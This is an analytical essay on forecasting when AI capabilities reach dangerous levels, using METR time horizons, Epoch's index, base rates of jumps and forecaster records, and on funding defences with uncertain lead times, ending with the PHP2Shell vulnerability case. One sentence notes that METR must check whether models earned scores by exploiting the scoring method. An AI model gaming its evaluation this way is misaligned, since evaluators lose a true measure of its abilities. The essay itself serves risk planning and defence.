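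The faster figure has more support from recent data. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's fitted doubling time for models since 2023 as 129 days, with a margin of error from 104 to 158 days. At those rates, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month in nine to 14 months. The newest figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is within that range, so the apparent further speed-up could be noise or a result of the new tasks METR added.

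The estimate also depends on the starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's November result as tasks of about a working week. A planner who took that to mean 40 hours would estimate a wait of 7.4 months until AI can complete tasks that take a working month, two months less than if they started from 27 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

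Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI model tools and runs it six times on each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is

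chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

When a task is as long as the model's horizon, the model has a 50% chance of success. The number b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task might be debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

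The human times also come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knows the system would usually be faster, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do work that would take an experienced employee 27 hours.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If METR had two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, it would pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. By January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

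METR was also starting to run short of tasks that the best models failed. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November report used longer tasks, which allowed higher estimates, and more open-ended ones, which are harder to score. METR's staff also have to check whether a model got its score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task.

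*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the speed of progress is better established than the current level. Allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between individuals, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move a forecast date by about 4.3 months. The estimated speed could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

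Multiplying task length by the same factor also may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth through that range is therefore a poor guide to later growth. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, which makes extrapolation from 27 hours more reasonable, as long as the pattern continues for tasks much longer than most of those METR has tested.

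### How a score above trend moves the date

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Because it rises by a steady number of points instead of doubling, the formula is simpler:

wait in years = (threshold − current score) ÷ points per year

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the earlier high of 169 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the usual rate, but some of that rise was already expected, and only the part above trend should bring a forecast forward. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was above the trend set by models before GPT-6 Astra.

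Suppose the trend had predicted 171 for November, and that a planner had picked 185 as the dangerous level. Both numbers are invented for the example. The new date depends on how the planner interprets the extra three points:

| Interpretation of the 174 | Wait until 185 |
|---|---|
| A fluke, with the underlying trend still at 171 | 12 months |
| A lasting gain, followed by the usual 14 points a year | 9.4 months |
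| A lasting gain, followed by 28 points a year | 4.7 months |

The planner can't tell from one score which row is right. A similar score from a second developer's model can make a fluke less likely, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 within days. Better error bars also help, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives the index better-justified ones. But the last two rows differ only in what happens next, so the planner needs scores from several more models to distinguish them, and by then may have lost half the time available.

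The index's scores are also harder to interpret than time horizons. We can picture a month of work and ask what a criminal could do with it, but we can't do that with a score of 185 until somebody links it to a particular ability.

### The threshold is usually a guess

Nobody has shown that an AI with a 167-hour horizon would let a criminal shut down a hospital. The figure is convenient because it is a round amount of work. If the true threshold were four times higher or lower, the estimated date would move by two doubling times, or about seven months on the faster trend.

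A planner can do better by starting from a specific attack. The British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert roughly 20 hours. On 20 February 2026, METR published its measurement of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which it later corrected to about 12 hours. With horizons doubling every 129 days, models would have reached 20 hours in late May. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could complete the attack, on 7 April, about seven weeks before that forecast date. METR's original figure of about 14.5 hours would have given a forecast of 20 April.

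This is a good result, but it's easier to choose the right measure and threshold after the event. On Epoch's hacking index, by contrast, the same model was about seven months ahead of the trend. The forecast also predicts only when a model will succeed in a test on a network with no defenders.

The 50% success rate is also an arbitrary threshold. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 167-hour task about 14% of the time. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would then have a 95% chance of at least one success, without waiting for a better model. In practice, repeated attempts help less than this, because a model can fail the same task every time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

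Other attacks need a higher success rate, because one failure would alert the victim. If the attacker needs an 80% chance, and b is again 1, the horizon has to be four times as long as the task, which takes two more doublings. The same measure can therefore give a later date for an attack that has to work the first time than for one that criminals can repeat cheaply.

### Do test scores carry over to real work?

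Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

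A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, it would reach any given level 18 months after benchmark performance did. Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly, so the delay would keep growing. But some of the gap may come from how he estimated the benchmark horizons, which was by converting scores on Epoch's index. He also discusses the objections that some tasks inside the companies may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead.

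Epoch AI examined the same question using its own work. In an October round with 11 tasks, the models could not yet replace its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On hand-graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The two have nearly the same score on the capabilities index, so a planner using the index alone would have treated them as about equally capable.

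The gap seems largest where the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and is easiest to use when a computer can check them.

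This delays some harms more than others. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so progress on tests may carry over fairly well to breaking into a system. Avoiding detection for weeks or negotiating a ransom takes more judgement. Making a pathogen also depends on physical experiments, and a score on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

### Unreleased models and faster research

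Public capability trends cover only the models that people outside the developer can test. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and some releases never get one. A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, in which case the chart shows the model's capabilities arriving later than they did.

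The delay before a model's release matters mainly for defence against states that can steal an unreleased model. A constant delay would shift the trend without changing its slope. But if developers hold back dangerous models for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, public progress will look slower than progress inside the companies.

AI may also speed up the research that produces better AI, which would make the trend steeper. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, scores on the company's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase, but had no decisive evidence. It estimated that capabilities in general were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to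 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from this, by simple extrapolation, that AI could be less than a year from handling the whole process of improving itself. Anthropic had some of the evidence redacted, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment.

The same scores may instead reflect a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, as dprkay (2026) suggested on LessWrong in *dprkay's Shortform*. In the invented example above, a score of 185 would then be about 5.8 months away.

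Some experimental evidence suggests that newer models speed up research. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant one of two Claude models and eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But this task has an easily measured result, so the study doesn't show how much AI helps someone choose what to study.

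Some measures of overall AI progress show acceleration and others don't. OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text break from the earlier trend, while Epoch's index does not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Epoch AI had earlier found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

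Faster research would bring distant dates forward the most. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for a horizon of one working month falls only from 9.5 to 8.7 months, but the wait for a horizon of one working year falls from 22 to 17. A planner should not simply halve the 3.6 months to allow for AI's help, because that figure already includes whatever help AI had given by November. Shortening the later doublings would be reasonable if AI keeps taking over more of the research.

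### From capability to disruption

Even a perfect forecast of AI capability would not tell us when harm will occur, because someone still has to use the capability. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that AI is improving quickly, but argues that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The paper calls for researchers to look for ways to make trials faster, rather than assume that AI will remove the delay or that nothing can be done about it.

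This argument is strong for hospitals adopting AI to treat patients, but much weaker for attacks on hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to go through the slow organisational adoption that holds back legitimate users. A criminal gang doesn't need to satisfy a regulator or consult a union. It can try a new model the day it downloads it, and if the model breaks something, the harm falls on the victim.

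Attackers also need time to learn what a model can do, choose targets and find ways to collect money without being caught. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) pointed to Epoch data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Like the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release, this could reflect either slow attackers or successful repairs. A planner could reasonably add some months for attackers' delays, but would have little evidence for choosing how many.

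Hospitals and other defenders are the kind of organisation that Kapoor and colleagues expect to change slowly. If that is right, defence will still take a long time, even as AI shortens the time available for it. Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risks.

Organisations decide when their own use of AI can start to cause harm. An AI agent can't mismanage a power grid until an operator gives it control of one. For that kind of accident, the operator's AI adoption plans are a better guide to timing than METR's chart, and the operator can delay the risk by waiting until safeguards are ready.

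## What do past surprises and expert forecasts add?

A trend line shows the average pace of progress, so it is least useful just before a jump like Mythos Preview. Counting past jumps gives a rough estimate of the chance of another by a given date, and comparing old forecasts with what happened shows how much to trust new ones.

### Which advances count as jumps?

Choosing a rule before counting jumps helps avoid counting whatever made headlines. Under one workable rule, a model counts as a jump if it beats the previous record on either the Epoch Capabilities Index or Epoch's separate index of hacking ability by at least four months' worth of progress at the rate of the time. Models that introduce the same new method within a few months of each other count as one jump.

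At the recent rate of 14 points a year, four months' progress is 4.7 points. An ordinary record is much smaller, at about two points, or seven weeks' progress. The lead on the general index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

The general index goes back to December 2021, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with scores from before 2023. The count below therefore covers the 48 months from December 2022 to December 2026. At least four advances pass:

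| Date | Advance | Reason for counting it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | No model beat it for about a year |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before it answers | 6 points above the previous record |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | About seven months ahead of the trend in hacking |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 points above the previous record |

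The evidence for o1 is the most direct. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o1-mini, a smaller model that had introduced the same method three months earlier, at 136.6. The 6.1-point difference equals about five months of progress at the newer rate, or nine months at the older rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-4's margin is harder to measure because the scores before it are uncertain, but Mantell and Stewart report that no later model has led for a third as long as GPT-4 did.

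Fable 5.2 only just passes, and Epoch's scores for the same model can differ by two points between publications. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while an October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart lists it at 166.

Sources disagree about how big an advance Mythos Preview was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that it was a jump in general ability as well as in hacking. *How good is Mythos?* finds that it was at most a few weeks ahead of the trend in hacking and a month or two ahead on many other benchmarks, partly because GPT-5.5 did equally well on comparable hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, so both models could have been ahead of the trend.

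In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd suggests other explanations for the Mythos result. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind. Anthropic may also have used an unusually large amount of computing power. In that case, it brought later progress forward, and the next jump might take longer.

Several famous advances don't count under this rule. GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020, before the scores begin. ChatGPT brought AI to a huge audience in November 2022, but the model behind it was only modestly better than what OpenAI already had. In the spring of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 beat the previous records by 2.0 and 2.4 points. AI made great progress in mathematics during 2026, but neither index measures mathematics alone.

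GLM-5.3 doesn't count as a jump either, because it set no record, but it made an advanced hacking ability publicly available. Counting jumps therefore misses some disruptive advances.

This rule is also less strict than it looks, because anyone who writes it in December 2026 already knows which models caused surprise. It is mainly useful for the future, because a planner who commits to it now can't later stretch it to fit the next model.

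### From a count to a chance

Suppose that jumps arrive at random with a constant average rate. Four in 48 months is one-twelfth of a jump per month, and the chance of at least one more within t months is

P(jump within t) = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

For the next six months, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Under this assumption, the time since the last jump doesn't affect the probability.

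Four events are too few to establish the rate, however. Four jumps in four years could easily come from a process that averages one every eight months, or one every twenty. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show how to allow for this. They begin by weighting each possible rate by 1/rate, which gives the same answer whether we measure time in days or years. After n jumps in T months, the weight on each rate is proportional to

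rate^(n−1) × e^(−rate × T)

Averaging the chance of no jump over all the possible rates, with these weights, gives

P(none within t) = (T / (T + t))^n

With four jumps in 48 months, the chance of none in the next six months is (48/54)^4, or 62%, which leaves a 38% chance of at least one. The constant-rate formula gives 39%, so uncertainty about the rate hardly matters over six months. It matters more over two years, where allowing for the possibility that the true rate is low reduces the estimate from 86% to 80%.

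This method avoids a flaw in Laplace's rule of succession, the traditional formula for such problems. After S successes in N trials, the rule puts the chance of success next time at (S + 1)/(N + 2). But time doesn't come divided into trials, and the answer depends on how we divide it. In Sevilla and Erdil's example, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if we treat the past decade as one trial, but 52% if we treat it as ten yearly trials.

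Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary jump when the observer chose the period independently of the events, which changes the exponent from n to n + 1. This lets the formula work even when no jump has happened yet. If the period starts with the first jump, they keep the exponent at n, since that jump was bound to be included. Starting the count at GPT-4's release gives about 40% for the next six months.

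The table shows how the six-month chance changes with the number of jumps in 48 months:

| Jumps counted | Constant rate | Uncertain rate | Uncertain rate, with an imaginary jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 21% | 30% |
| 4 | 39% | 38% | 45% |
| 8 | 63% | 61% | 65% |

The choice of formula matters much less than the count, unless the count is very small. A sceptic who removed Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 would count two jumps. Someone who kept both and added leaps in single skills such as mathematics might count eight. Starting in January 2020 adds GPT-3, which gives five jumps in 83 months and a chance of about 30%.

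A planner might count only the jumps that made a serious harm much easier to cause. Mythos Preview is arguably the only one of the four that did. With n = 1, the formula becomes T/(T + t), the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule for estimating how much longer something will last from its age alone. Under this rule, something that has lasted four years has an even chance of lasting at least four more.

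Gott's rule needs so little information that it is convenient but also easy to misuse. The imaginary jump lets the same formula apply to an event that has never happened. Nobody has caused a pandemic with AI in the past 48 months, so the formula would put the chance at 11% over the next six months and 50% over the next four years. Those estimates come almost entirely from the imaginary event. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula this way when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and against using it when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast period.

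### What if the rate is rising?

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that such rules treat events as independent, whereas improving technology should make an advance more likely over time. The dates above are weak evidence for this. The gaps between the four jumps shrank from 21 to 16 to 7 months, and three of the four jumps came in the second half of the period. But even if the rate were constant, three or more of four jumps would fall in the second half 31% of the time.

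The effect on the forecast could still be large. Suppose the rate has been doubling every two years. Four jumps in 48 months would then imply a current rate of about 0.154 a month, almost twice the average for the period. If the doubling continued, the chance of a jump within six months would be 64% instead of 39%.

Progress on the general index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the acceleration at 90% and dates it to April of that year. It is less clear whether progress has sped up again. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company had one acceleration, so what looks like a second overall acceleration may be Anthropic's models making the same change later. If so, it would be a mistake to assume that accelerations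 will keep coming.

A base rate can also become useless when the process behind it changes. *An in-progress experiment* set out to test whether Laplace's rule predicts how many mathematical conjectures people will resolve over the following three, five and ten years. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. Past counts of conjectures resolved by human mathematicians could not have predicted this.

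### Jumps in older technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. It counted a jump as large if it equalled at least a century of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly produced a large jump. The most extreme was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

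The ten events account for 14 large jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, because one event can affect several trends (AI Impacts, 2015). Nearly a third of the trends had a large jump, but that doesn't mean AI has a one-in-three chance of one. AI Impacts chose trends in which it suspected jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Some of the trends also cover centuries or millennia, and large jumps occurred about once every thousand years per trend.

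We can't put that rate into the formulas for AI, because it is for jumps worth a century of progress, which would be 1,400 points on Epoch's index. The jumps counted above were worth months of progress. The study is more useful for showing when jumps happen and what follows them.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. AI's move to reasoning models fits the pattern, since Epoch AI found that on three of four measures these models brought both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as fast. After a jump, a planner should therefore move the forecast's starting point and also give some weight to faster progress.

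Whether a trend has large jumps also seems to depend on what it measures. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked overall performance. The sample is small and selected, but it suggests that a jump in one skill, such as building exploits, is more likely than an equally large jump in general ability. The only two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

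Some jumps came from steady progress. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Similarly, an AI model that can complete all but one step of an attack may do little harm, but a small improvement could make the attack work. Grace thinks someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted the sudden rise in the speed of long-range weapons. Defenders may get more warning from testing each step of an attack than from recording completed attacks.

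### How good have forecasters been?

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

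| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
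| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Experts on a standing forecasting panel also underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI did so within a year of the report.

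Todd scored the forecasts in October, though many were for the end of 2026, and he doesn't correct for the bias this creates. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same problem, because it scores predictions for the year five months early. One of them, on the time horizon, already looked too low by March.

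The errors also aren't independent. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends, but progress stayed on the fast one. Other forecasters who hedged the same way would have been wrong on many questions because of that one mistake, which makes their record look worse than it should. Forecasters were right, though, when they predicted little effect on GDP and employment by now.

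Other scorecards give very different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts made a year ahead with results at the end of 2025. Forecasters did well on some tests. On FrontierMath, they expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their worst miss was on the test that matters most to a hospital's defenders, Cybench, which measures hacking ability. They expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

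AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had resolved by August, only one had come true. The misses include forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when two AI pioneers expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years; it took 39. Neither list measures how often forecasters are right in general, because the first tracks predictions that drew attention for being bold and the second includes only incorrect ones. They do show that forecasters can be decades too early, which is worth remembering after 18 months of underestimates.

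### What do forecasters expect now?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicted AI fully automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Two of its creators found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. At that pace, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, which would make those dates earlier. But they also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would make the dates later unless AI speeds up the research enough to compensate.

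The expert panel was much more cautious. In 2025, its median member expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. In the April and May 2026 survey, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

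Some of the panel's percentages are also easy to misread. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* noticed that one question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of them will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%.

The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work is another reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, though it matters less for a narrow skill such as building exploits.

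### From three estimates to a range of dates

The hospital in the earlier example needs 18 months to replace its computers. If the dangerous threshold is a time horizon of one working month, the fast trend reaches it about 9.5 months after METR's November 2026 measurement, and the slow trend reaches it after about 18 months.

A planner can use the forecasters' record to weigh the two trends. Those who expected a return to slower progress have recently done badly, but events have also unfolded more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. It would be reasonable to give the fast trend an 80% chance and the slow one 20%, though these numbers are a judgement and can't be derived from the data.

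The base rate of jumps then widens the range of dates. Suppose there is a 38% chance of a jump in the next six months, and that a jump would bring the threshold forward by seven months, as Mythos Preview did in hacking. The trend already includes the effect of past jumps, so the planner can't just subtract seven months from the trend date. One correction is to add the average effect (38% of seven months, or about 2.7 months) to the date in every case, then subtract seven months in the cases with a jump. This keeps the average date for each trend the same.

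| Case | Chance | Frontier model reaches the threshold | Open-weight model, 4–7 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trend, with a jump | 30% | Late April 2027 | August to November 2027 |
| Fast trend, no jump | 50% | Late November 2027 | March to June 2028 |
| Slow trend, with a jump | 8% | Late January 2028 | May to August 2028 |
| Slow trend, no jump | 12% | Late August 2028 | December 2028 to March 2029 |

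The median falls in the second row. If the hospital orders its computers in December 2026, they will be ready in June 2028, which is at most a few months late in that case. A planner who looked only at the median might accept the risk without accounting for the 30% chance that the hospital will be exposed for six to nine months.

Whether that chance justifies extra spending depends on how much the hospital could lose. Suppose a temporary defence costs $200,000 and would prevent $2 million of expected losses in the early case, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of the early case is above 10%. That chance would be about 17% with two past jumps instead of four, and about 49% with eight. The planner would buy the defence either way, so they don't need to settle which models count as jumps first.

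The true range is wider than the table shows, because the threshold of a working month is a guess. A planner who consults only one trusted expert is still likely to get too narrow a range, and may miss the early dates. On the expert panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

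## What should be funded now if the date is unknown?

A planner with only a range of dates still has to decide which projects to start. The simplest rule compares the time available with the lead time:

value of starting now = harm averted × chance that the time available exceeds the lead time − cost

If the dangerous capability arrives at random at a constant average rate, the chance that it takes longer than L months is e^(−L/m), where m is the average wait in months. If the average wait is 12 months, an 18-month project has a 22% chance of finishing before the capability arrives, and a six-month project has a 61% chance.

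Suppose the hospital's new computers take 18 months to install, cost $2 million and would prevent a single attack that does $10 million of damage as soon as the capability arrives. Their expected benefit is 22% of $10 million, or $2.2 million, barely more than their cost. A firewall that takes six months to install and prevents only half the damage has an expected benefit of $3 million.

### When finishing late still pays

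The rule treats a late defence as worthless. That is right for a single attack on the first possible day, but criminals usually keep attacking. Suppose instead that the hospital loses an average of $100,000 a month from the capability's arrival until its defences work. The expected number of months without protection is then

L − m × (1 − e^(−L/m))

The table applies this over five years, again with an average wait of 12 months.

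| Project length | Chance of finishing in time | Expected months of exposure | Exposure added by starting a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 1.3 | 0.4 months |
| 18 months | 22% | 8.7 | 0.8 months |
| 36 months | 5% | 24.6 | 1.0 months |
| No project | – | 48.1 | – |

The 18-month project will probably finish late, but it still removes about 39 of the 48 months of exposure. It costs $2 million and saves $3.9 million.

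The last column shows that delaying a long project does more harm than delaying a short one. By the time a three-year project ends, attackers will almost certainly have the capability, so each month of delay adds a month of exposure. A six-month project may well finish before they have it, in which case a short delay adds no exposure.

The pattern of harm matters as much as the date. If planners fear a single, immediate attack, they should favour quick measures. If they expect attacks to continue for years, they should also start slow measures now. A pandemic falls between these cases, because a vaccine factory that is too late for the first outbreak may be ready for the next.

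### How long do defences take?

Past projects give a rough idea of lead times. The last column again assumes an average wait of 12 months.

| Measure | What happened | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency software patch | Developers of the programming language PHP released a repair 71 days after researchers reported a critical flaw in 2026 | 82% |
| Screening DNA orders | White House rules published in April 2024 were to bind federally funded buyers a year later | 37% |
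| Respirator stockpile | In March 2020, the US government planned to buy 500 million over 18 months | 22% |
| Replacing old hospital computers | Britain agreed to fund Windows 10 for the National Health Service in April 2018, but 14 months later about three-quarters of its computers still ran Windows 7 | Under 31% |
| New vaccine factory | Britain signed a deal with Moderna in December 2022, and the factory opened in 2025 | Under 14% |
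| Better ventilation in schools | Congress provided money in March 2021 and gave schools until September 2024 to commit it | 3% if a school used the whole period |

Industrial control systems can take longer to replace than any of these. In 2024, San Francisco approved a contract to replace a train control system that loads its software from floppy disks, and expected the work to continue into the 2030s.

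More money would shorten some of these lead times but not others. DNA suppliers already had screening software in 2024, but the screening rules stalled because a new administration ordered a rewrite in May 2025. Respirators were scarce in 2020 because factories had too few machines. 3M had kept spare ones since the SARS outbreak and doubled its output within about two months. In schools, a portable air filter works on the day it arrives, while new ducts need a design, a contractor and an empty building.

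A planner should therefore ask how much of a lead time the decision, manufacturing and installation each take up. A school that can't replace its ducts for three years could buy portable filters this month.

### PHP2Shell: 12 days to find, 71 days to fix

A large share of the world's websites run on PHP. In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. One occurs when a request makes PHP run out of memory at the wrong moment. PHP may then treat half-finished data as valid, which can let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

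In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation admits that a developer found the first signs of this flaw in 2024 while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software or creating a new weakness. The team made decisions by consensus, few people understood that part of the code, and nobody had yet shown that an attack would work. Work on the repairs stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources.

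On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began to audit PHP under an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, it reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The repair became the PHP Foundation's top priority but still took 71 days, and staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The Foundation says several people could work on the repair full time only because it had money to pay them.

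The planned release then went wrong. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that rumours spread online two days before the planned date, and that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The software company Chainguard had received the repair in advance so that its customers could update promptly, but it published the repair before the agreed time, which let attackers study it while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified publishing early, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports aren't credible.

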